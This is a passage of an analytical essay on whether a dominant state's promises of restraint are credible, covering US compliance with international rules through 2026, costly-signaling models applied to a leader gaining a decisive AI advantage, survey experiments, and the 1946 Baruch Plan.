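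Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, without a treaty requiring it and more than two years before the 1972 convention banning them opened for signature. The United States destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) recounts the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option, so they saw some value in it. But germs act slowly and unpredictably on a battlefield, and the United States could deter a germ attack with its thousands of nuclear warheads. It also stood to gain if poorer states concluded that biological weapons were not worth having. Nixon kept the chemical arsenal, for which the military had more use.

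The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own program. American officials grew suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The United States accused Moscow of cheating but did not resume producing the biological weapons it had renounced. This is some evidence of restraint without a reciprocal benefit, although the United States gave up little because it had a nuclear deterrent.

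The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen looked for restraint in ordinary alliance politics. His *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), which Jervis cites on American responsiveness to its allies, examines decisions in the Korean War, the Suez crisis, the nuclear test ban talks and the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that the Europeans influenced Washington far more than their military strength would predict, partly because the allies had come to see consultation as an obligation and partly because the Europeans found supporters inside the American government. In Korea, for instance, Britain pressed Washington not to widen the war into China, and in the test ban talks it kept pushing for an agreement when American officials were divided.

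The evidence for allied influence is clearer than the evidence for a binding rule. Many American officials shared the British fear of a wider war with China, so Britain was supporting one side of a debate in Washington. Suez is an awkward case for the theory because Britain and France attacked Egypt without consulting the United States, which then used financial pressure to make the British stop. Jervis thinks American willingness to listen is hard to separate from NATO's existence. Trachtenberg attributes the allies' influence mostly to their political weight in the contest with the Soviet Union, and little of it to the institution. If he is right, that influence should have shrunk when the contest ended.

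### The record of 2025 and 2026

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN system. The list includes the 1992 climate convention, the basis for later climate agreements. Few of these bodies could have forced Washington to do anything it seriously opposed, so leaving them is weak evidence of how it treats binding rules. It does show that the administration expected to lose little by leaving.

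Greenland was a sharper test because the United States was pressuring Denmark, a NATO ally. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs unless Denmark agreed to sell the island, and for a time he would not rule out force. The UN Charter forbids threats of force against another state's territory. Trump cited national security, but a 1951 agreement with Denmark already gave the United States wide rights to operate bases there. The rules blocked ownership, which would have added only modest military value. European governments prepared to retaliate and stock markets fell. On January 21, Trump said he would not use force, then withdrew the tariff threat and announced the outline of a future deal. The rule held, at least for the moment, but fear of retaliation explains the outcome at least as well as respect for the Charter does.

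On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran without Security Council authorization. The UN Charter allows force without that authorization only in self-defense against an armed attack. The stakes were high, since Washington had spent two decades trying to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. The Council could not have stopped the war because the United States would have vetoed any attempt.

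Between the Greenland threats and the Iran war, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries like his had always known the story of a rules-based order was "partially false", because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. He said these countries had gone along because American power also provided benefits such as open sea lanes and a stable financial system, but he thought the bargain no longer worked. De Gaulle had been blunter in the 1960s, when, as Trachtenberg quotes him, he called NATO a sham that disguised America's "stranglehold on Europe".

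Carney's admission weakens one of Ikenberry's arguments, that weaker states' willingness to join is a sign that American commitments reassured them. By Carney's account, Canada joined without believing that the rules would constrain the United States in a hard case. But he is a politician looking back, and he gave this account while urging middle powers to rely more on one another. Canadian officials in 1949 or 1990 may have had more faith in the rules than he suggests.

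### Whether domestic courts did the binding

Ikenberry expected a democracy's own institutions to make it keep its promises. American courts have enforced such promises only when Congress has turned them into domestic law. In 1988 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by Americans living in Nicaragua to enforce the World Court's judgment and stop aid to the rebels. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that another World Court judgment, on the rights of Mexican prisoners, did not bind American courts without a statute, and Texas then executed the prisoner who had brought the case.

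In one case from the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, the rules did constrain the United States. Porter's 2018 Cato Institute paper notes that lawyers advising the Bush administration justified suspending the Geneva Conventions. But in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court struck down the military commissions set up to try detainees, partly because they violated the conventions. The Court could do so because Congress had written the laws of war into the military code.

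The Court's ruling of February 20, 2026 concerned a larger interest. Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to put tariffs on goods from almost every country, and they had raised well over $100 billion. The justices held, six to three, in an opinion by Roberts, that the act did not authorize tariffs. The administration stopped collecting them. No trade panel could have achieved this while the World Trade Organization's appeals body lacked a quorum. On the day of the ruling, the administration also announced a new global tariff under a different law, which caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it.

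A domestic court therefore bound the government on a matter that the president considered central. But the justices were enforcing limits on a power that Congress had granted, and Congress could pass a broader law at any time. Foreign exporters benefited only because American importers had sued. The ruling on tariffs also did not affect the power to impose sanctions under the same 1977 act, which is the basis for the sanctions on the International Criminal Court. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges are suing in the United States to overturn both the sanctions on them and the order behind those sanctions. Their suit will test how far American law protects foreigners whom the government punishes for applying an international rule.

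### Schweller's test

Schweller's test is whether departures from the rules become rarer as the hegemon declines, as Jervis would expect, or more frequent, as Gilpin would. Putting the American cases in date order gives a rough version of this test.

| Years | What the rule stood in the way of | Stakes | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Ending the drain on gold reserves | High | Dropped the gold promise |
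| 1984–86 | Pressure on Nicaragua | Disputed | Broke its notice rule, rejected the judgment |
| 1985–2001 | Wider missile defense tests | Moderate | Kept the ABM Treaty |
| 2001–02 | Deploying missile defenses | Moderate | Left the ABM Treaty lawfully |
| 2002–08 | Immunity from the criminal court | Moderate | Punished members, then eased off |
| 2003 | Removing Saddam Hussein | High | Invaded Iraq |
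| 2025–26 | Shielding Americans and Israelis from the court | Moderate | Sanctioned the court itself |
| 2026 | Acquiring Greenland | Modest | Threatened Denmark, then drew back |
| 2026 | War on Iran | High | Went to war |

On its face, the result favors Gilpin. The open collisions cluster after 2000, and those of 2025 and 2026 came faster than any before. Over the same period, China's share of the world economy grew almost fivefold. The habits Jervis hoped would accumulate did not stop an administration from attacking institutions its predecessors had supported for decades.

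The table leaves out covert operations, so it understates how often the United States broke the rule against intervention in the 1950s and 1960s. In those decades it often did so in secret. It helped overthrow governments in Iran and Guatemala and sponsored the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. A count that included covert operations might show no upward trend in breaches, only a shift from hidden ones to open ones. Hiding a breach takes effort, so governments that hid theirs presumably expected to suffer if others found out. If so, the fall in secrecy suggests that the expected penalty has fallen.

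The timing also fits Gilpin poorly in one respect, because the United States invaded Iraq when its military dominance was near its peak. Much of the latest surge belongs to a single president, which makes it hard to separate the effects of decline from one man's preferences. Gilpin expected rising powers to challenge the hegemon's rules, but here the hegemon is challenging them itself. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, separate a state's attitude to the distribution of military power from its attitude to the rest of the international order. They call a state "reformist" if it is content with the first and wants to change the second. A reformist hegemon would depart from its own rules even if it were not declining.

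The behavior of some other member states fits Jervis better. States kept joining the International Criminal Court even though its most powerful opponent was the United States, which had led the postwar order. The court had 104 members in March 2007, after four years of American pressure, and has about 120 now, although Hungary and a few others have moved to leave.

The hardest cases are too few to establish much by themselves. Four times, in 1971, 1984–86, 2003 and 2026, a rule that the United States had accepted blocked something it regarded as vital, if one accepts the government's own description of its interests in Nicaragua. It broke or abandoned the rule each time, though its lawyers disputed that the wars in Iraq and Iran were illegal. If the four cases are independent and any rate of breaking such rules seemed equally likely beforehand, the standard estimate of the chance that it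 breaks the next such rule is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 percent. This is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55 percent.

The estimate would fall to (4 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 63 percent, if historians found two forgotten occasions on which the government kept such a rule. Forgotten occasions probably exist, because a war that a president decides against leaves much less evidence than one he fights. Schweller concedes that this makes Jervis's argument difficult to test. All four decisions were made when other states could punish the United States only lightly, so they are a poor guide to what it would do if breaking a promise brought heavy and certain punishment.

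## Which kinds of cost make a promise of restraint believable

A leader whose past compliance proves little can still try to make its next promise believable, usually by attaching a cost to it. Without a cost, a leader that means to break the promise could make it as easily as one that means to keep it. Costs differ in when the leader bears them and in whether its later behavior changes their size. Some kinds that work well for threats do almost nothing for promises of restraint.

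A cost can make a promise of restraint believable by revealing what the leader wants, or by changing what the leader would gain by breaking it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits James Fearon with separating these two mechanisms, which earlier writers had often confused. For example, a contractor who flies across the country at his own expense to bid for a job shows that he is keen to get it. If he agrees to pay $5,000 for every day the work runs late, he has a reason to finish on time, however he feels about the job.

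### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, examines threats. A government that says it will fight over territory may be bluffing, and its opponent knows this. To make the threat believable, the government can tie its hands, for instance by making the threat in public, so that voters will punish a leader who backs down (an "audience cost"). Or it can sink costs by spending money at once, for instance on moving troops. In Fearon's model, governments never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

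Few real signals are purely sunk costs or purely ways of tying a government's hands. In "Military Coercion in Interstate Crises," Slantchev (2005) points out that a government pays for mobilizing troops whatever happens next, but the mobilization also makes victory more likely if war comes, which gives the government more reason to fight. When he models both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, noticed that these two mechanisms differ in two respects at once. A government pays a sunk cost immediately and regardless of what it does later, and it pays an audience cost later and only if it backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, treats timing and conditions separately and so arrives at four kinds of cost. For a promise of restraint, they work as follows:

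| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Whether keeping the promise changes the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No |
| Installment | Later | No |
| Tying-hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks the promise |
| Reducible | At once | Yes: it recovers the payment if it keeps the promise |

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and guarding and maintaining it for years afterward is an installment cost, which he puts at about $260 million a year for a NATO base. A government can stop paying installments, so he thinks this kind of signal may need a penalty for stopping.

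His example of a reducible cost is a program of bomb shelters, which is expensive now but partly repays the government if war comes, because the shelters reduce the harm. President Kennedy did something similar during the Cuban missile crisis when he evacuated American families from the base at Guantánamo. Both measures show a willingness to fight. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that the leader recovers its costs by holding back.

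### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Every threat contains a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he also believes that he won't be shot if he stops. The political scientist Reid Pauly studies this promise under the name "coercive assurance", according to the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). The state making the threat has to persuade its target that the threat is conditional.

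Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that strong states find it difficult to make promises of restraint believable. A strong state's threats are more believable because it is more willing to use force, but that willingness also makes its assurances less believable, since it can come back with another demand. The paper cites research on the Korean War suggesting that Mao stopped believing American promises of restraint after American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950.

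Cebul and colleagues also cite Libya. Before dismantling his nuclear program, Muammar al-Gadhafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government, which Cebul and colleagues say "arguably" broke those assurances. Washington had given up very little to make the promise, and by 2011 Gadhafi no longer had the program that had made his cooperation valuable.

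Sunk costs can make a threat believable because the government that most wants the disputed territory also has the most to gain from convincing its opponent, so it will spend more than a bluffer would. A promise of restraint reverses these incentives, because a leader that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has more to gain from their trust than one that plans to leave them alone.

### The model

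Patell and Guest work this out in the appendices to their paper, with a set of small games that they adapt partly from Fearon's. The players are a leader and a rival. The leader has a type, a hidden preference that is either restrained or aggressive. It knows its own type, and the rival knows only the odds. The game then runs in three steps:

1. The leader sends a signal by paying or pledging some sum.
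2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack first. If it attacks, the game ends and both sides bear the cost of the conflict.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can get its way and keep doing so. It then chooses whether to use that advantage to dominate the rival.

This example replaces the letters in the appendices with numbers. A conflict reduces each side's payoff by 10. Domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and it reduces the rival's payoff by 200. Peace without domination is worth zero to both sides. If the leader sends no signal, the rival attacks when it thinks the leader is more than 5 percent likely to be aggressive, because a 5 percent chance of losing 200 is as bad as a certain loss of 10.

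Burning money doesn't make a leader's promise of restraint believable in this example. A restrained leader would burn up to 10, because it gains only by avoiding a conflict that would cost it 10. An aggressive leader would burn up to 110, because it avoids the same conflict and then gets to dominate the rival. A rival that sees a leader burn 8 therefore learns nothing, since either type would do it. Offering to burn 50 would be worse, because only an aggressive leader could come out ahead after spending that much.

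A cost above 110 would deter the aggressive leader, but the restrained leader already drops out at 10. The game therefore has no separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two types send different signals. Installment costs also fail. The leader owes them whether or not it dominates the rival, so they do not affect its choice once it has the power to do so.

A penalty for breaking the promise has a different effect. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating the rival. If the penalty is 60, it still nets 40, so it makes the promise, waits until it has the advantage and then breaks its word. A penalty of 100 cancels the gain, and any higher penalty makes domination a loss, so the rival can safely wait.

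The penalty deters an aggressive leader from breaking the promise, but the state receiving the promise still doesn't know which type of leader it faces. Making the promise costs nothing to a leader that will keep it, and with a penalty this large both types will keep it, so both make it. This is a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types send the same signal.

An aggressive leader that holds back because of such a penalty is practicing costly restraint, which therefore doesn't require a well-meaning leader.

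A reducible cost has the same threshold. A leader that deposits 100 and gets it back only if it leaves the rival alone has no reason to dominate. Unlike a penalty, the deposit doesn't have to be collected later from a state that has just become far stronger than everyone else. But in the model, the leader loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway.

Patell and Guest find one situation in which a promise does reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader may hate leaving an advantage unused, because the rival could build powerful AI of its own and catch up. Suppose this leader would lose 15 by leaving the advantage unused and 120 by using it after promising not to. It would then lose at least 15 if it promised, but only 10 if it refused and accepted the conflict, so it would refuse. A leader that does promise must therefore be the restrained type.

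This works only if the leader is so aggressive that it prefers war now to a peace that ties its hands. A rival that wants to avoid war is better off learning nothing about the leader's type, because then there is no war and neither type of leader dominates it.

### Gains that grow and leaders that change

The penalty has to be large compared with the value of domination when the leader could achieve it, and a growing lead raises that value. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty of 100 that is enough when domination is worth 100 will fail if domination turns out to be worth 300. The lead can also make the penalty less painful. A fine equal to 5 percent of a country's annual output would hurt today, but if AI made the economy ten times larger, the same fine would be only half a percent of output.

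Reputation has this weakness in a severe form, because a state with a decisive advantage might hardly need other states' cooperation. In the earlier inequality, T ≤ δV/(1 − δ), a larger lead raises the temptation T and lowers V, the yearly value of that cooperation. Voters at home are an uncertain substitute, since Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. They think some reputational cost would remain, since a leading state that could outgrow its rivals would give something up by ruling them as a tyrant instead. But they judge that this is probably not enough by itself.

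The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a government's preferences change. Officials leave and their successors may want other things, and the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Cebul and colleagues describe how Otto von Bismarck, after defeating Austria and France, took no Austrian territory and built a reputation for restraint through treaties. That reputation helped prevent an alliance between Russia and France for years, but Bismarck's successors undermined it.

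In the appendix on this problem, the rival is sure that the leader is restrained today but sees some chance, p, that it will turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. Waiting costs the rival p × 200 on average and attacking costs it 10, so it holds back only if

p ≤ 10/200 = 5 percent.

That leaves very little room. A government that has watched American policy toward the International Criminal Court reverse twice since 2020 might reasonably put the chance that Washington will change its mind well above one in twenty. If the rival also sees a 3 percent chance that the present leader is already aggressive, only about 2 percent is left for a later change.

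The 5 percent limit applies to the chance that the leader turns aggressive later and dominates the rival despite the penalty, not to the chance that it turns aggressive at all. In the model, every aggressive leader values domination at 100, so a secure penalty of more than 100 would stop a leader that turned aggressive later as well as one that was aggressive from the start. A leader that changed would dominate the rival only if it valued domination more than anyone expected or if the penalty had lost its force.

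One reason to prefer penalties to demonstrations of good character is that a large enough penalty binds both a leader and its successor. Even if a leader proved beyond doubt that it was restrained, that would prove nothing about its successor.

The limit also depends on the cost of attacking. If the rival expected nuclear retaliation and put the cost of a conflict at 100, it could tolerate a 50 percent chance of an aggressive leader. Fear of war thus partly substitutes for reassurance. But if the rival could secretly sabotage the leader's AI program at a cost of 2, the limit would fall to 1 percent. Sabotage might only delay the leader, however, whereas an attack in the model settles the matter permanently.

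Leaders may not agree to a sufficient penalty. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that scholars have misread the Cold War and that states avoid tying their hands, preferring flexible commitments because they fear ending up in the wrong war. His argument is about promises to fight, and this fear applies less to a promise of restraint, which can't drag anyone into a war. But governments also want flexibility for circumstances they can't foresee, which is why the ABM Treaty had a withdrawal clause. Patell and Guest themselves warn that penalties of the necessary size would be politically hard to accept.

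### A rival with doubts

The argument so far has treated the rival as certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, but real governments are less sure. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: whether AI can produce such an advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival.

These probabilities multiply, so if the rival puts the first at 40 percent and the second at 50 percent, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader will ever be able to dominate it. Since 0.2 × 0.25 is 5 percent, the rival then holds back as long as it puts the chance that the leader would use such power at no more than 25 percent, which is five times the earlier limit.

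Partial penalties become useful here. Suppose the rival sees a 40 percent chance of an aggressive leader, split evenly between moderate leaders that value domination at 50 and ambitious ones that value it at 100. A penalty of 60 would stop the moderates, leaving a 20 percent chance of a leader that would seek domination anyway. A rival unsure of the leader's coming advantage would now wait, though it would have attacked without the penalty. A rival certain of that advantage would still attack.

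Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. Nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomization and other ways of delivering its weapons. If rivals accept this, they have less to fear from a leader's AI and less need for its promises of restraint.

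Other states may not accept a promise of restraint. Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whatever its actual capabilities. He also notes that attackers might be able to hide cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, so the prospect of retaliation might not deter them. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals are capable of, because it invites miscalculation.

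This seems to conflict with the view that uncertainty makes restraint easier to demonstrate, but the two can be reconciled. A rival with good reasons to doubt the leader's advantage will attack less readily, while one that knows nothing about the work in the leader's laboratories may greatly overestimate all three probabilities.

An adversary that expects to catch up, or to find some other source of strength, also doesn't need a promise that lasts forever. If it thinks the leader's advantage will last eight years, it needs a penalty that will still hurt the leader in eight years, which is easier to design than a permanent one.

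### What experiments show

Nobody can run an experiment on a state about to dominate all the others, so in the closest studies ordinary Americans judge hypothetical disputes.

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues gave 1,028 respondents a story set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to a group of islands that Japan administers, threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. Versions of the story varied in whether China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region, and in whether China had kept a territorial deal with Vietnam for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more.

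Respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely China was to contest the American military presence even if Washington gave in. Chinese superiority lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18 points, while China's record of keeping its deal with Vietnam raised it by 0.34. Superiority raised belief in China's threat by 0.40 points, but the record with Vietnam did not affect belief in the threat. Respondents who read that China had kept its deal were also about 13 percent less willing to resist its demand.

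These effects are modest, and the stronger state had only regional superiority, far short of a decisive advantage. A good record more than made up for superior power here, but it might not do so when the gap is enormous. Respondents also gave China credit for restraint even though the story did not mention whether it had any reason to break its deal with Vietnam. Perhaps people assume that keeping a deal is always a sacrifice. If so, a leader could build a reputation on cheap restraint more easily than Bayes' rule would justify.

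Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, points out another problem with that experiment. In the version where China broke its word, it also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression. Takei's survey therefore kept the behavior the same. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future military buildup by either China or Japan, and some also read that the buildup could count as breaking the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

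Learning about the breach reduced respondents' belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who said they would likely believe them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by 0.16 points, and the drop of five percentage points in the share likely to believe its commitments was not statistically significant. Other measures moved less, and respondents did not become clearly less willing to work with either government.

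The result for Japan is more worrying for anyone relying on a hegemon's reputation, because the states whose cooperation a hegemon most values are often its allies, and they will be the most forgiving if they judge as these Americans did. A leader's reputation at home can also fail to make a promise believable. Some experiments found that American voters punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, but Takei reports that a later attempt to repeat one of them did not find the effect. Even real anger among voters can't reassure a foreign government that does not expect it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) makes this point about threats, and it should hold for promises too.

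Quek tested all four kinds of cost, again with threats. In December 2017 he told 1,707 American adults that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over some territory, and he varied the kind of cost that X attached to the threat and its size. Respondents rated the chance that X would carry out the threat from 0 to 6. The average scores were:

| Kind of cost | Free threat | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
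|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At low levels, three of the four kinds of cost did not improve credibility. Their scores fell slightly, perhaps by chance or perhaps because a small cost can look like a lack of resolve. High costs improved credibility, though the gain for installment costs over a free threat could also be due to chance. Only the reducible cost improved credibility at both levels.

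That advantage may be partly due to the wording. A free threat is identical in all four versions, yet its score ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than most of the effects of cost. The reducible-cost version had the lowest score when the threat was free and drew level with the tying-hands version when the cost was high. The high-cost scores are more informative, because the two costs that depend on later behavior scored about 0.6 points above the two that don't. This agrees with the model, which favors conditional costs. But respondents also took a large sunk cost as a sign of sincerity, which in the model would be a mistake if the leader were promising restraint.

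### Questions to ask of any offer

A promise's depth is how far it makes the leader depart from what it would have done anyway. An outsider can assess this on the day of the promise, without waiting for years of compliance. The best evidence is what the leader was planning and funding before it made the offer. If its own generals have already rejected a weapon, a promise not to build it gives up nothing that year, even if breaking the promise carries a heavy penalty. The penalty may still matter later. The ABM Treaty hardly constrained the United States in the 1970s, but it did once Reagan wanted missile defenses.

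A promise of restraint is more believable if the leading state would lose something by breaking it. Money the state has already spent on summits, new institutes or gifts to other countries is gone whether or not it keeps its word, and an aggressive state would have spent it too. The spending may do good, but a rival should not treat it as protection. Under some agreements, such as the ABM Treaty, a state loses something by breaking its promise but almost nothing by withdrawing lawfully.

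A promise of restraint is more believable if the penalty for breaking it grows with the leader's advantage. A fixed sum deters less as the leader grows richer, while a share of its output or revenue grows along with it. Neither side can know in advance what domination would be worth, so a penalty that looks excessive when the leader signs may turn out to be about right. The leader will argue for a smaller one, and may do so in good faith.

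Whether a penalty makes a promise of restraint believable depends partly on who could still collect it. Nicaragua won its case against the United States at the World Court but never received any reparations. The importers who challenged the American tariffs did better because they had a domestic court that the administration obeyed. A company that leads in AI is easier to penalize than a hegemon because its own government can fine it or cancel its contracts, at least while the government remains the stronger of the two.

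A state with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from foreigners trying to collect a penalty for breaking its promise. That leaves enforcement to its own courts, legislature and voters, who might welcome the gains from breaking the promise, or to a third party that has held a valuable asset of the state's since before it gained its advantage. If only the states it has just overpowered could collect the penalty, the penalty is worthless, whatever sum the agreement specifies.

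## The American offer to give up atomic weapons in 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put the technology under an international body and then give up the bombs. Few historical cases are as close to Patell and Guest's model, in which a leader with a growing advantage promises not to use it. The offer failed, so nobody learned whether Washington would have kept its word. But the plan was to be carried out in stages, so we can ask what the United States would have lost at each stage and who could have forced it to keep its promise.

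### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and three business executives.

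In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, own or run everything dangerous, from uranium mines to research on explosives. They rejected a scheme in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, because they doubted that inspectors could police plants that stayed in the hands of rival governments. Under their plan, countries could do safer work under license. A government that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever it meant to do with the uranium, so inspectors would not have to guess at its motives.

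The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have their own to fall back on. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants by force. As things stood, they wrote, other countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret atomic programs of their own.

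The plan also relied on "denaturing", a treatment that was supposed to make reactor fuel useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this hope misguided in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the period for lessons about technologies such as AI.

The consultants acknowledged that the United States would have to share some knowledge at once, because other governments could not judge the plan without it. Acheson's committee estimated that this might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb program by as much as a year. The Authority would take physical control later, first of raw materials, then of production plants and finally of explosives. Some plants would stay on American soil throughout, so if the plan collapsed midway, the United States would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". According to Acheson's cover letter, the country need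 not stop making bombs when the Authority opened, only "at some stage".

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch spoke to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946, and Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints the speech. He kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to block them. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, so there would be no time for debate.

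Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The offer was subject to American "constitutional processes", including Senate consent.

Washington had considered a looser sequence in a State Department draft of December 1945, which let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took that plan to Moscow but left out key passages on stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them.

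Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch made too much of the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Baruch's rule would also have taken away the United States' own veto in atomic matters, which it hardly needed in those years.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

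Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 with a plan that reversed the order. The UN's three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have required signatories to promise never to make or use atomic weapons and to destroy any they had within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

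Only the United States had bombs, so the three-month deadline for destroying them applied to it alone. The Soviet Union would have given up only the right to build bombs, and no outsider could have checked whether it was building them. By the standard that critics apply to the American offer, Gromyko's offer required even less sacrifice from the country making it.

At a closed meeting in July, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet position then shifted. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned his superiors that they seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from Stalin's personal files that in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within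 the Security Council system. By the end of the year Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still rejected any limit on the veto over punishment and still wanted an early ban on atomic weapons.

Baruch pressed for a decision before the year ended. On December 30 the commission adopted a report built on his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) called this a triumph for the American plan in *1946*, a dispatch for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

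### What each stage would have cost the United States

| Stage | What the United States would have given up | Could it have taken this back? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | Enough theory to explain the plan | No |
| Authority set up | Most of its remaining scientific knowledge | No |
| Control of raw materials | Its secret hold on uranium supplies | Partly |
| Control of production | Legal control of its plants | Yes, by seizing those on its soil |
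| Full control | Its bombs, and the knowledge of how to build them | The bombs, within months |

The early stages put some American advantages at risk. The United States offered some knowledge, which is hard to take back, before any treaty existed. An American-British trust was also secretly buying up uranium, and an international survey of raw materials might have exposed it. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that the trust controlled 97 percent of world output.

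But these losses were small compared with the loss of the bombs and the plants that made them, which the United States would have kept until the end of the transition. The size of that final loss depends on how long the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted. In 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised that other countries could catch up within four years, while Groves usually said twenty. If the transition had taken six years, the United States would have lost fourteen years of monopoly by Groves's estimate, but none by Bush and Conant's, because the monopoly would already have ended.

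Even then, the United States would have lost its weapons. It had only about seven in January 1946 and thirteen at the end of 1947, but after rapidly demobilizing its army, it counted on them to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Giving them up in the last stage would therefore have been a deep commitment, but the United States might never have reached that stage.

No one could easily have forced the United States to give up its atomic weapons. Under the commission's report, the UN body would have decided when each stage was complete, which would have made it harder for Washington to stall by calling the controls inadequate. Without a veto, the Security Council could in principle have ordered sanctions against the United States, but the United States was the only atomic power, and most of the council's members were its allies or depended on its aid.

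Congress could also have obstructed the offer. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, barred sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The act cut off even Britain, which had helped build the bomb, though a treaty could have overridden it. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed during the war to keep cooperating, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that Truman ignored the agreement when he learned of it.

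### How the plan looked from Moscow

The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey near the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then walked away. They describe the survey as covering Soviet resources without American reciprocation. Baruch actually proposed surveying the whole world, but the Soviet Union had far more to lose because secrecy was one of its few protections.

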